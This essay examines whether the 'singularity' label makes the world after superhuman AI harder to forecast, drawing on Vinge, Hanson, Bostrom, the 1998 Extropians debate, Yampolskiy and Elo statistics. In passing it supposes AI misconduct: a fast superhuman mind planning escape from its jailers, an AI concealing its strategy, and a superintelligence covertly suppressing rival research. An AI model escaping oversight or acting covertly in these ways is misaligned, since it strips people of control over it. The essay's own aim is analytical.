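# Does calling transformative AI a "singularity" hinder forecasting of the world after it?

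## What "singularity" means and which claim is in dispute

In discussions of artificial intelligence, "the singularity" usually means the arrival of intelligence greater than any human's. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word with a 1993 essay and tied it to the claim that people living before the event cannot foresee the world after it. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, reply that people can foresee some of it, and that telling them otherwise discourages them from trying. The question here is whether calling transformative AI a singularity makes its effects harder to forecast. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The question is difficult partly because "singularity" has several meanings, only some of which concern prediction.

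### From von Neumann to Vinge

The idea of a point at which prediction fails is older than computers. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points". One example is a traveller on a watershed between two valleys, where a nudge too small to notice determines which valley they end up in. Maxwell was writing about small causes with large effects, such as the single spore that blights a potato crop, and not about intelligence.

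The technological use of "singularity" began with a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled discussing ever-faster technical progress, which seemed to be nearing a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam's sentence doesn't mention machines smarter than people. It also doesn't claim that the change would be unpredictable, since someone could have a fair idea of how human affairs would change even if they changed beyond recognition.

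In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop, in which capability rises very fast, an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended. Although he got the date wrong, the whole passage is a forecast, with a cause, a consequence and a rough probability.

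Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted both passages but thought that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress and that Good had not followed the runaway to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. It might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and Vinge would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Once it arrived, "our old models must be discarded". Vinge added that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future.

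Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained the term "singularity" with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". "Less knowable" is considerably weaker than "unknowable", and much of the later argument depends on that difference.

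The mathematical analogy has also caused problems. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is how fast it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Knowledge grows exponentially when φ is 1, but becomes infinite on a definite date when φ is above 1. For example, if φ = 2, the starting stock is 1 and g = 0.02 per year, then X = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which reaches 2 after 25 years, 5 after 40 and 50 after 49, and has no finite value at year 50.

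Few people, if any, think real progress would do this. Sandberg thinks such an equation can describe growth well for a while and then stop applying. The equation forecasts well up to year 49 and breaks down at year 50, but a better equation might work past that date. Vinge never meant that anything becomes infinite, and in 1998 he conceded that this suggestion was probably the name's greatest weakness.

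### Three ways of sorting the meanings

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher and early advocate of taking the intelligence explosion seriously, objected to people conflating different ideas about the singularity and separated three schools of thought. Each school makes a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves that can be used to predict roughly when AI will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that a world with minds smarter than ours will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that such a world is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, holds that smarter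 minds will use their intelligence to make minds smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that this quickly leads to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the event-horizon school's claim that the world after that point can't be predicted. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school's claim that progress would not continue at today's pace once much faster minds arrived.

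By 1998, Anders Sandberg had classified the meanings of "singularity" differently, dividing them into three. One was the "transcension", in which people become something wholly different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. Another was the inflexion point, where the S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off. The third was the wall, or prediction horizon, a date after which events become too weird for us to predict or understand much of them. By 2009, Sandberg had counted nine meanings in the literature, which fell into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence.

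Bostrom's list, also from 1998, is the clearest because each item is a separate claim. "Verticality" is the claim that technical progress will become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that someone will create an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, a definition Bostrom gave that August (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). "Unpredictability" is the claim that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

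| Whose list | Meaning of "singularity" | Claim about forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating change | Strong form: forecasting works, with fair precision |
| Yudkowsky | Event horizon | Strong form: forecasting is impossible |
| Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion | None about its limits; the school itself forecasts a rapid rise |
| Sandberg | Transcension | What people turn into is unknowable |
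| Sandberg | Inflexion point | None about its limits; the idea is itself a forecast of slower growth |
| Sandberg | Prediction horizon | Little is predictable after a certain date |
| Bostrom | Verticality | None |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | None |
| Bostrom | Unpredictability | Knowledge of the world afterwards is out of reach |

Only four of the nine entries put a limit on forecasting, and accelerating change, in its strong form, promises the opposite.

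People still mix these meanings. In June 2025, Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes, so nobody outside can see what happens inside. Yet Altman went on to predict what lies beyond it. He expected that systems that produce novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant, and people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman conceded that the discoveries of 2035 are hard even to imagine. But the singularity in his essay "happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve, as Kurzweil described it, even though Altman uses Vinge's term.

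Readers then added their own meanings. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is Good's idea. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quoted the same line as an example of end-times prophecy. In 2026 a forecaster's newsletter, Telling the Future, used "singularity" to mean a point of no return. The forecaster did not know whether we are approaching one and worried more about the next few years, but thought that the world beyond it depends on choices people make about AI now. That dependence is hard to reconcile with the claim that we cannot see past a singularity.

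### Why the claims come apart

Bostrom asked whether, if verticality and superintelligence turned out to be true and unpredictability false, we should say that there was no singularity or that Vinge had mistaken its nature. He regarded this as a purely verbal question. But whether the first two claims could be true and the third false is a substantive question. Verticality and superintelligence are claims about what will happen, while unpredictability is a claim about what people can know beforehand. Inferring unpredictability from the other two requires a further premise, for instance that nobody can foresee anything about what a mind will do without being as clever as that mind.

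That is a strong premise. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, but adds that better-than-random prediction remains possible. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make next, but they knew it would try to win, and it won. Speed alone does not justify the premise either, because a process that runs ten times faster produces results sooner, but those results are not necessarily harder to predict.

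In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the case for self-improving machines quickly becoming far more intelligent than people rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Thorstad's target is a singularity in the sense of a break in history after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. A reader could fully accept or reject Thorstad's argument without taking a view on whether we can foresee the world after that break.

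The claim in dispute is the unpredictability claim, which holds that nothing useful can be known in advance about the world after superhuman intelligence arrives. Bostrom took superintelligence and very fast change seriously, but he was "not at all sure" that the claim would hold even if both came about.

### The 1998 discussion

Much of the argument on both sides goes back to one exchange. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any single point critically. So Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian. Those four did not contribute, but thirteen people did, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Hanson, the physicist Michael Nielsen and several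 science-fiction writers. Vinge answered each of them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. The participants already found the subject interesting, so the exchange is a better source of arguments than of evidence about what experts in general believed. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

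The exchange narrowed the dispute. Vinge reduced the position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinge called this the mild form of the claim and thought it very credible. Vinge's intuition still favored the strong form, that superhumans would be unknowable, but Vinge admitted having no decisive argument for it and finding a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Hanson (1998) granted in *Singularity*, one of the first posts in the open debate, that it was hard to object much to the mild form.

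In a post from 16 September, Hanson gave up on the attempt at a focused debate, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The complaint has some merit. The mild form of the claim is easy to defend because it rules out so little, and only the strong form gives anyone a reason to stop forecasting.

### What counts as a prediction

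To predict, in the sense that matters here, is to assign unequal probabilities to possible futures. Suppose someone sorts the ways the world might look in 2060 into four kinds and, knowing nothing, gives each a 25% chance. A forecaster who has good grounds to exclude one of the four can raise the others to about 33% each. In the units of information theory, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 1.6. The forecaster still has no idea which of the three will come about, and has made a prediction all the same. (The numbers depend on how one sorts the futures in the first place, and no single way of doing it is obviously right.)

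Unequal probabilities show predictive skill only if, over many questions, they are more accurate than equal ones. A forecaster's prediction horizon is how far ahead that advantage lasts, and it differs between questions. For example, demographers can say a fair amount about how many eighty-year-olds will be alive in 2060 but very little about who will be in government then. Bostrom argues more generally in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability is a matter of degree and varies between aspects of the future.

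Predictions can also be very coarse. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the open debate, observed that a butterfly understands nothing about people but still benefits from avoiding them, because its instincts treat any large animal as a possible threat. Hanson (1998) had proposed a similar test that July, in reply to someone who doubted that any sensible speculation about superintelligence was possible. He asked whether forecasts about 2098 made today are more accurate, on average, than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. If superhuman intelligence arrives before 2098, the strong claim implies that today's forecasts are no more accurate, which is a bold thing to believe.

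People who write about the future also make different kinds of statement. Vinge's expectation that superhuman intelligence would come between 2005 and 2030 is a plain forecast. A conditional forecast has the form "if X happens, Y will follow" and leaves open whether X will happen. Good's argument is a conditional forecast if its date is removed. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, with or without a probability. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings, as Lindsay recounts. In one, safety regulation leads to a beneficial superintelligence, and in the other, a race leads to human extinction. *AI 2027* can include both without contradiction because a scenario doesn't claim that its events will happen. Vinge likewise said that the scenarios in the 1998 replies were not consistent with one another, and saw nothing wrong with that.

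But if a writer adds that regulation makes the happier ending more likely, the scenario becomes a conditional forecast about the post-AI world, meaning society after AI can do nearly all the work that people do. Someone who holds the strong form of Vinge's claim can still write scenarios, as Vinge did for a living, but cannot say that any choice made before the event makes any particular outcome after it more likely.

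## The case that the world after superhuman AI cannot be predicted

Few people foresaw how cars or computers would change society, so anyone who thinks superhuman intelligence would make prediction impossible has to explain how it differs from earlier technologies. Vinge's answer, which the philosopher Max More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, was that creatures smarter than us would drive the world and the human race would "no longer be at center stage". Forecasters can draw on their own experience of being human to guess what people will do with a new machine, but they have no experience of being superhuman to help them guess what those creatures would do.

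The argument that we can't predict the world after superhuman AI has four parts. Superhuman minds might think in ways we can't follow, work too fast for us to keep up, make our social concepts obsolete, and make choices that nobody less clever could predict.

### Minds we might not understand

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind in 1993. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running faster. Vinge thought even this would be hard to contain. A prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly would have the equivalent of almost two years to plan an escape for every minute the jailers had. But the plans would still be human plans, and a forecaster could make some progress predicting them by asking what clever people do when they have plenty of time.

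Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he plainly thought it would not. If strongly superhuman minds are to us as we are to dogs, thinking about them for longer won't help us understand them. Vinge also compared us to goldfish, which implies an even wider gap.

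In the 1998 discussion, More used the same dog example against Vinge. He argued that if speeding up a dog's mind never produces a human one, then speeding up a human-level AI may never produce strong superhumanity. This is a good reason to doubt that strongly superhuman minds will follow quickly from human-level AI, but it doesn't help anyone predict what those minds would do if they arrived.

Hanson rejected the comparison itself because it relies on the idea that all creatures sit on one scale of intelligence and that none can understand another much higher up. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on whether one can think abstractly at all, and on how much one knows about minds in general. Goldfish can't understand us because they seem to have no abstract thought. Humans acquired general language, which can express a huge range of claims, and have used it to build sciences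 of mind. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson accepted that understanding the most capable new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet, but saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to us.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, made a related point in a July 1998 message that Hanson quoted. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a simple universal machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. People who expect AI often rely on this thesis to argue that a computer can do whatever a brain does. Sullivan found it incoherent for them to then expect AI to do something beyond universal computation.

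In practice, though, universality guarantees very little. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out any program, but might need longer than the age of the universe, and could finish without understanding what the program was for. Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to think our position differs from a goldfish's, but they don't show that we could understand a superhuman mind soon enough for the understanding to be useful. When Vinge restated Hanson's view, he added that such understanding might come slowly.

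Finney supposed, for the sake of argument, that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people tells us little. But they do have a working model of the world, which includes food, threats and places to live. In his view, the fair test is whether that model predicts human behavior in those terms. Ants, cockroaches and lice do well by this test, since they have thrived alongside people for a very long time. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some of what posthumans do without coming close to understanding them.

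Natural selection shaped the insects' instincts over many generations of contact with large animals, but people have never lived alongside superhuman minds. Even those instincts don't protect an ant from a bulldozer. The example shows that coarse predictions can work across an enormous gap in intelligence but may leave out the events that matter most.

### Simulation at higher speed

Vinge's second argument compares how fast evolution, people and machines solve problems. Natural selection tests solutions in the real world, where each trial takes a lifetime. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would take us into a regime as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within a century.

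The argument works better as a claim about how far ahead in time forecasters can see, because faster change isn't necessarily harder to predict. Suppose a forecaster can foresee about 20 years of progress at the ordinary rate. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same foresight covers only two years. At a thousand times the ordinary rate, it covers about a week. The forecaster then knows almost nothing about the next month, despite being as able as before to anticipate the next steps.

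Hanson thought timing was the central issue. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would admit that they can't say much about what our descendants will be like after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's view is radical because it predicts comparable change within a few years. Hanson doubted that faster processors would speed up progress that much. Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century computers became vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

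Finney replied that computers had until then done only a tiny share of the world's thinking, so their effect on progress might not have shown up yet. This seems right to me for the twentieth century, when computers did calculations but very little research.

 

More also argued that very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for slower people to cooperate. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however quickly anyone analyzes the data. So the forecasting horizon would shrink most in fields that consist mainly of thinking, such as mathematics and software, and least where progress depends on building things or persuading people.

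### Concepts that may stop applying

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

Suppose a mind makes a thousand copies of itself in the morning, sets each to work on part of a problem, and merges them all in the evening. A census taker would not know whether to count one person or a thousand, and an economist would have the same problem counting workers. A court would not know who was bound by a contract that one of the copies signed. Vinge thought that even the usual ideas of good and evil presuppose separate, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them.

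This is probably the best of the four arguments, because overlooking a possibility is worse than misjudging its probability. The forecaster in the earlier example sorted the possible worlds of 2060 into four kinds and gave each a probability. If the real 2060 fits none of the four, adjusting the probabilities will not help, and the forecaster has no way of noticing that something is missing from the list.

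But Vinge's argument itself depends on a conditional forecast that strongly superhuman minds, if they arrive, will be able to copy, merge and resize themselves. He also argued that immortal minds would have to grow, because a mind that lived forever without growing would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He suggested that the ethics of such a world might distinguish self from others by how much information flows between them. These guesses may be wrong, but Vinge was trying to work out the new concepts in advance, and nothing in his argument shows that this must fail. An economist who cannot count workers might count hours of work instead. Ecologists already face a mild version of the problem of counting individuals in aspen groves, where thousands of apparent trees can be shoots from a single root system, and they can still study how a grove spreads.

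Many of the questions people most want answered also don't depend on the new concepts. For example, whether any biological humans are alive in 2100 has a yes-or-no answer, whatever the other minds around them are like. But it is hard to find grounds for an answer, because a theory that assumes separate individuals with stable wants may lead to bad predictions even when the question is clear.

### Predicting a smarter agent's choices

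Yampolskiy's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

The same reasoning appears, with more conditions, in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. (Arbital was an online reference work on AI alignment, with Yudkowsky as its main contributor.) If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. The principle covers only domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly, so no machine can play it at a superhuman level. The principle also concerns only what people can predict "without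 machine aid". A reader commented that someone could learn Deep Blue's next move by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but at one position a minute, without sleep, a search of a billion positions would take about 1,900 years.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reaches a related result through game theory. If a person is rational, chooses freely and knows an AI's strategy, the AI cannot outperform that person in every game, because the person can pick the best reply. An AI that outperforms people in every game must therefore face opponents who don't know its strategy, don't choose rationally, or don't choose freely because the AI can predict or control their choices. On this account, hiding its strategy from a rational opponent is one way for an AI to be superhuman, but not the only way.

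Yampolskiy also cites more general limits from computer science. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. But this limit applies to programs however intelligent they are, so it gives no reason to expect prediction to fail specifically when superhuman intelligence arrives. Yampolskiy also notes that the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found processes that nobody can predict in full detail without running them, but that follow simpler rules when described more coarsely.

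The proof applies only to choices. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play like Deep Blue, but you can know that it will win without being any better at chess, so knowing this involves no contradiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which we become less sure of what an agent will do as it gets smarter, and more sure of the outcome.

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea, you might give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You now have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue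 makes it, it is probably a strong one you overlooked, and your prospects are worse than you believed. Knowing Deep Blue's aim and skill therefore helps you predict the outcome in a way that your move probabilities alone don't.

Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of knowledge. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and the difference between two ratings yields an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A handbook from FIDE, the world chess federation, gives a formula that closely approximates its tables:

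P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the stronger player's lead in rating points and P is that player's expected score per game. When D is 400, P is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Without knowing any of the moves, we can forecast that the stronger player should score about 91 points over 100 games, perhaps from 86 wins, 10 draws and 4 losses.

Results from real games roughly match the Elo formula. The statistician Jeff Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analyzed 1.54 million games played between October 2007 and August 2010. In the 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points, the stronger player scored 88.2%, somewhat less than the 92% in FIDE's table. Favorites generally did a little worse than their ratings implied, as if the true gap were five-sixths of the official one. With that correction, the formula gives 87% for a 400-point lead. At leads of 700 points or more, the stronger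 players scored about 98% to 100%.

Ignoring draws, a 91% chance of winning leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the result, compared with 1 bit for an even match. Someone with no idea which of 20 legal moves comes next has 4.3 bits of uncertainty about that move. As the gap in skill widens, the result becomes more certain, but the stronger player's moves become no easier for the weaker player to guess.

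### What the chess case needs

The forecast about Deep Blue depends on knowing its goal. Its programmers built it to win, and the rules of chess define winning exactly. Yampolskiy points out that people may know the goal of an AI in the wider world only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Even knowing a precise goal might not let us predict much. Bostrom observed in 1998 that someone who knew the future would contain as much pleasure as possible might still be unable to work out what physical arrangement would achieve this.

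Most people forecasting a chess game care only about the result, not about steps such as a queen sacrifice, but people living in a world that a superintelligence is rearranging would care a great deal about the steps. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. The proof's restriction to particular choices is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because some of those choices could be disastrous for the people affected.

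Chess also limits players to a known set of moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody has a comparable list of what a superintelligence could do in the world. The Elo formula also gives a confident prediction only when one player is much stronger. It gives two equal players an expected score of 0.5 each, so a contest between equally capable AIs with opposed goals could be as hard to predict as any contest between people.

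Even when observers know an AI's goal, they cannot always predict whether it will achieve it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied what observers who know an AI's measure of success can infer about what it would do in a new environment. They assumed that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observers watch it.

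Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I will call A and B.

The observers know exactly how patients fare on treatments A and B. Hospitals then start using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the observers have seen, but one leads the AI to prefer A for the new patients and the other leads it to prefer B. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean the AI expects B to work better, the observations show only that the value is between −0.4 and 0.8. If the AI has the wrong model, it will choose the worse treatment while trying to help.

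Bellot and colleagues call an AI "weakly predictable" in a situation if observers can rule out at least one of its options, and "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all but one. Broadly, ruling out options is easier when the new circumstances were common in the environment where observers watched the AI. A world transformed by superhuman AI would presumably be full of circumstances that were rare or absent before. The result gives the unpredictability claim some support, but it also shows that observers can use an AI's past behavior to rule out some options in some new situations.

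An AI might also have no stable goal to know. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into bias and variance. Bias is the consistent part, as when a model picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. They measured incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for a model that always errs in the same way and 1 for a model whose errors follow no pattern.

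The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Size had mixed effects. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and seemed less consistent on the hardest, though that second effect was less clear. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

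The tested models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, let alone a superintelligence. The measure also covers only errors, and larger models made fewer of them. If an AI usually achieves its aim and occasionally fails at random, the reasoning about Deep Blue still works most of the time. Forecasting the random failures would be more like an insurer estimating how many factories will burn down next year, which requires a record of past fires.

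### Ignorance of details or of everything

The unpredictability claim requires that forecasters can know nothing useful about the world after superhuman AI, but the four arguments support only the weaker conclusion that there is a great deal they can't know. Dan Clemmensen, a participant in the Extropians discussions of July 1998, came close to stating the stronger claim outright. He thought it impossible to assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence.

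Hanson asked whether Clemmensen could explain why. A few days later he added that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. Clemmensen answered that for black holes he could consult the literature or an expert. When Hanson offered a paper with mathematical predictions about one aspect of the world after a singularity, Clemmensen called it well reasoned but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the superintelligence's structure and motives.

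Clemmensen had a point, since nobody has observed a superintelligence and there are no experts on how they behave. But doubtful assumptions are a reason to spread probabilities widely, not to give up on assigning them. A result that follows from most of the assumptions that seem reasonable deserves more weight than one that follows from hardly any of them. Clemmensen also weakens the case by making an exception for the laws of physics, because ruling out some futures is already a prediction.

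In 1998, Vinge defended only the mild claim and had only an intuition for the strong one. He admitted that several of his reasons for it depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems.

Vinge had moved toward a milder view partly because it occurred to him that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what happens in our own minds is unconscious. A superhuman might similarly resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, with a vast hidden organization doing the work and a fairly ordinary mind at the top making the decisions. Vinge found such a creature "fairly imaginable". Sullivan thought companies already work this way. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, but a human chief executive runs the firm that makes it.

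Vinge returned to the stronger language in a later talk. According to Stewart Brand's summary in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he still expected a transformation so profound that its other side is "unknowable". It is hard to tell from a summary whether he meant this any more literally than in 1998, when he also said he liked to speculate about superhumans.

Hanson accepted the mild claim and also granted that higher technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. By then the two agreed that people would understand a superhuman world less well than they understand past advances, but could still say something about it.

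Even if all four arguments are sound, they establish no more than that. A dog that cannot understand its owner's reasons can still learn when it will be fed, and a poor chess player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. But the unknown details can be important. A forecaster who is confident that a superintelligence will get what it wants, but has no idea what that is, cannot predict whether any people will survive.

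## The charge that calling the future unknowable stops people from studying it

People can admit that much about a superhuman world is out of reach and still study the rest. Several contributors to the 1998 discussion complained that those who called the future unknowable were giving up on the rest too. If the contributors were right, the unpredictability claim is partly self-fulfilling, because people learn little about a future they don't study.

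### The complaint and Vinge's answer

Hanson and Bostrom both described calling the future unknowable as a "mental block". Hanson wrote that Vinge's word "unknowable" was keeping a great many smart people from thinking seriously about the future past a certain point. He added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of "singularity". He noted in passing that people convinced they knew nothing about the outcome would have no reason to try to steer it.

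Sandberg wrote that many discussions ended with the remark that we can't predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He was referring to one of his three meanings of "singularity", the transcension, in which people become something wholly different. He thought it the most dangerous of the three because it was the most overwhelming. He also worried that it made many people feel helpless, since they saw the event as all-powerful and inevitable. Helplessness is a separate problem from unpredictability, because people can feel helpless about something they can predict, such as their own death, and still take an interest in something they can't, such as next year's football.

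Another contributor, Peter McCluskey, blamed the name. He thought the idea did some good by getting people to expect an S-shaped curve instead of steady change. But he thought the word's mathematical overtones discouraged realistic thinking by encouraging people with apocalyptic leanings to imagine a sudden vertical jump. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Since the transcension was the idea that worried Sandberg most, the change might not have helped much. Vinge liked "the transcendence", but pointed out that it also has religious associations.

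Nielsen thought Vinge's view needed three hypotheses. The first was that AIs would come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered, and the second was that we could make no predictions beyond that point. The third, which he called the "Defeatist Hypothesis", was that new technology would make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there was no point in trying to predict. Nielsen replied that even if technology will make all of that possible, people don't yet know what the laws of physics allow, and they can work on that now.

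Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they would be unknowable. He said that doing so was fun, and that it was "a matter of life and death" if the change came gradually, presumably because people would then have time to act on what they had worked out.

Vinge hoped for a gradual change but didn't think it the most likely outcome. In the email debate that followed, which included Finney and colleagues, he ranked a very sudden takeoff first. He ranked second a future with no singularity at all, in which people never learn to manage complex software. Two other routes tied for third: people using computers to augment their own intelligence, and society and its machines gradually merging into something like a single organism. He called betting on any of this foolish. Someone who trusted this ranking could conclude that studying the aftermath was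 probably useless. But one could also argue that the more sudden the change, the more of the thinking people have to do beforehand.

Vinge did think people could use scenarios to identify signs that the singularity was coming. He would count it as a sign if engineers began to build their largest software systems by methods more like biology than ordinary engineering. Another would be lasting unemployment caused by technology. Neither sign would show what the world would be like after the singularity.

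### Dan Clemmensen's reason for losing interest

The charge is that believing the world after superhuman AI is unknowable leads people to study it less. The most direct evidence comes from Clemmensen, who said this about himself. After writing in July 1998 that nobody could assign probabilities to a superintelligence's actions, he added, "That's why I'm very interested in prognostications up to the advent" of superintelligence, and "relatively uninterested" in the era after it. His *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) had the same focus, setting out to define the event and describe the ways it could come about.

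When Hanson asked what he meant, Clemmensen conceded that he could assign any probability between 0 and 1, but said he couldn't defend one choice over another. He then listed seven pairs of motives and actions. For example, a superintelligence that wanted to become more intelligent quickly might turn the solar system into a computer. One that wanted to die might switch itself off. One that thought humanity was wonderful as it is might go into hiding and suppress any research that could produce a rival. He asked how anyone could put probabilities on these motives, or on each action following from its motive. He also asked whether human ideas of motive and action apply to a superintelligence at all.

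The next day he described his position as a "uniform probability distribution" over the physically possible futures. Such a distribution isn't neutral, because its probabilities depend on how the futures are divided. Equal weights on his seven pairs give about a 14% chance that the superintelligence protects people as they are. If the futures are instead divided into those in which it does this and those in which it doesn't, equal weights give 50%. Choosing a uniform distribution therefore requires preferring one division to the other, and anyone who does so has begun to forecast.

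When Hanson proposed his test of whether forecasts about 2098 had improved since 1898, Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, replied that essentially they had not. Clemmensen didn't go quite so far. Hanson argued that a forecaster who had only learned to consider a wider range of futures would still be more likely to give some probability to the right one. Clemmensen agreed that such a forecaster would do better than someone from 1898, such as Mark Twain, who would probably have considered only human futures. But he didn't think this deserved much credit or helped anyone improve the forecast further. He added that a superintelligence that liked Twain's work might build the future Twain had imagined, in which case Twain would have been right for the wrong reason.

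By 20 July, Hanson had concluded that both men were "rejecting inquiry". He replied that people know a lot that they can't express in equations, and that people who know nothing about a subject today might still learn something by trying. The best experts on banking already know things that are relevant to banking after a singularity, although nobody has written a book with that title.

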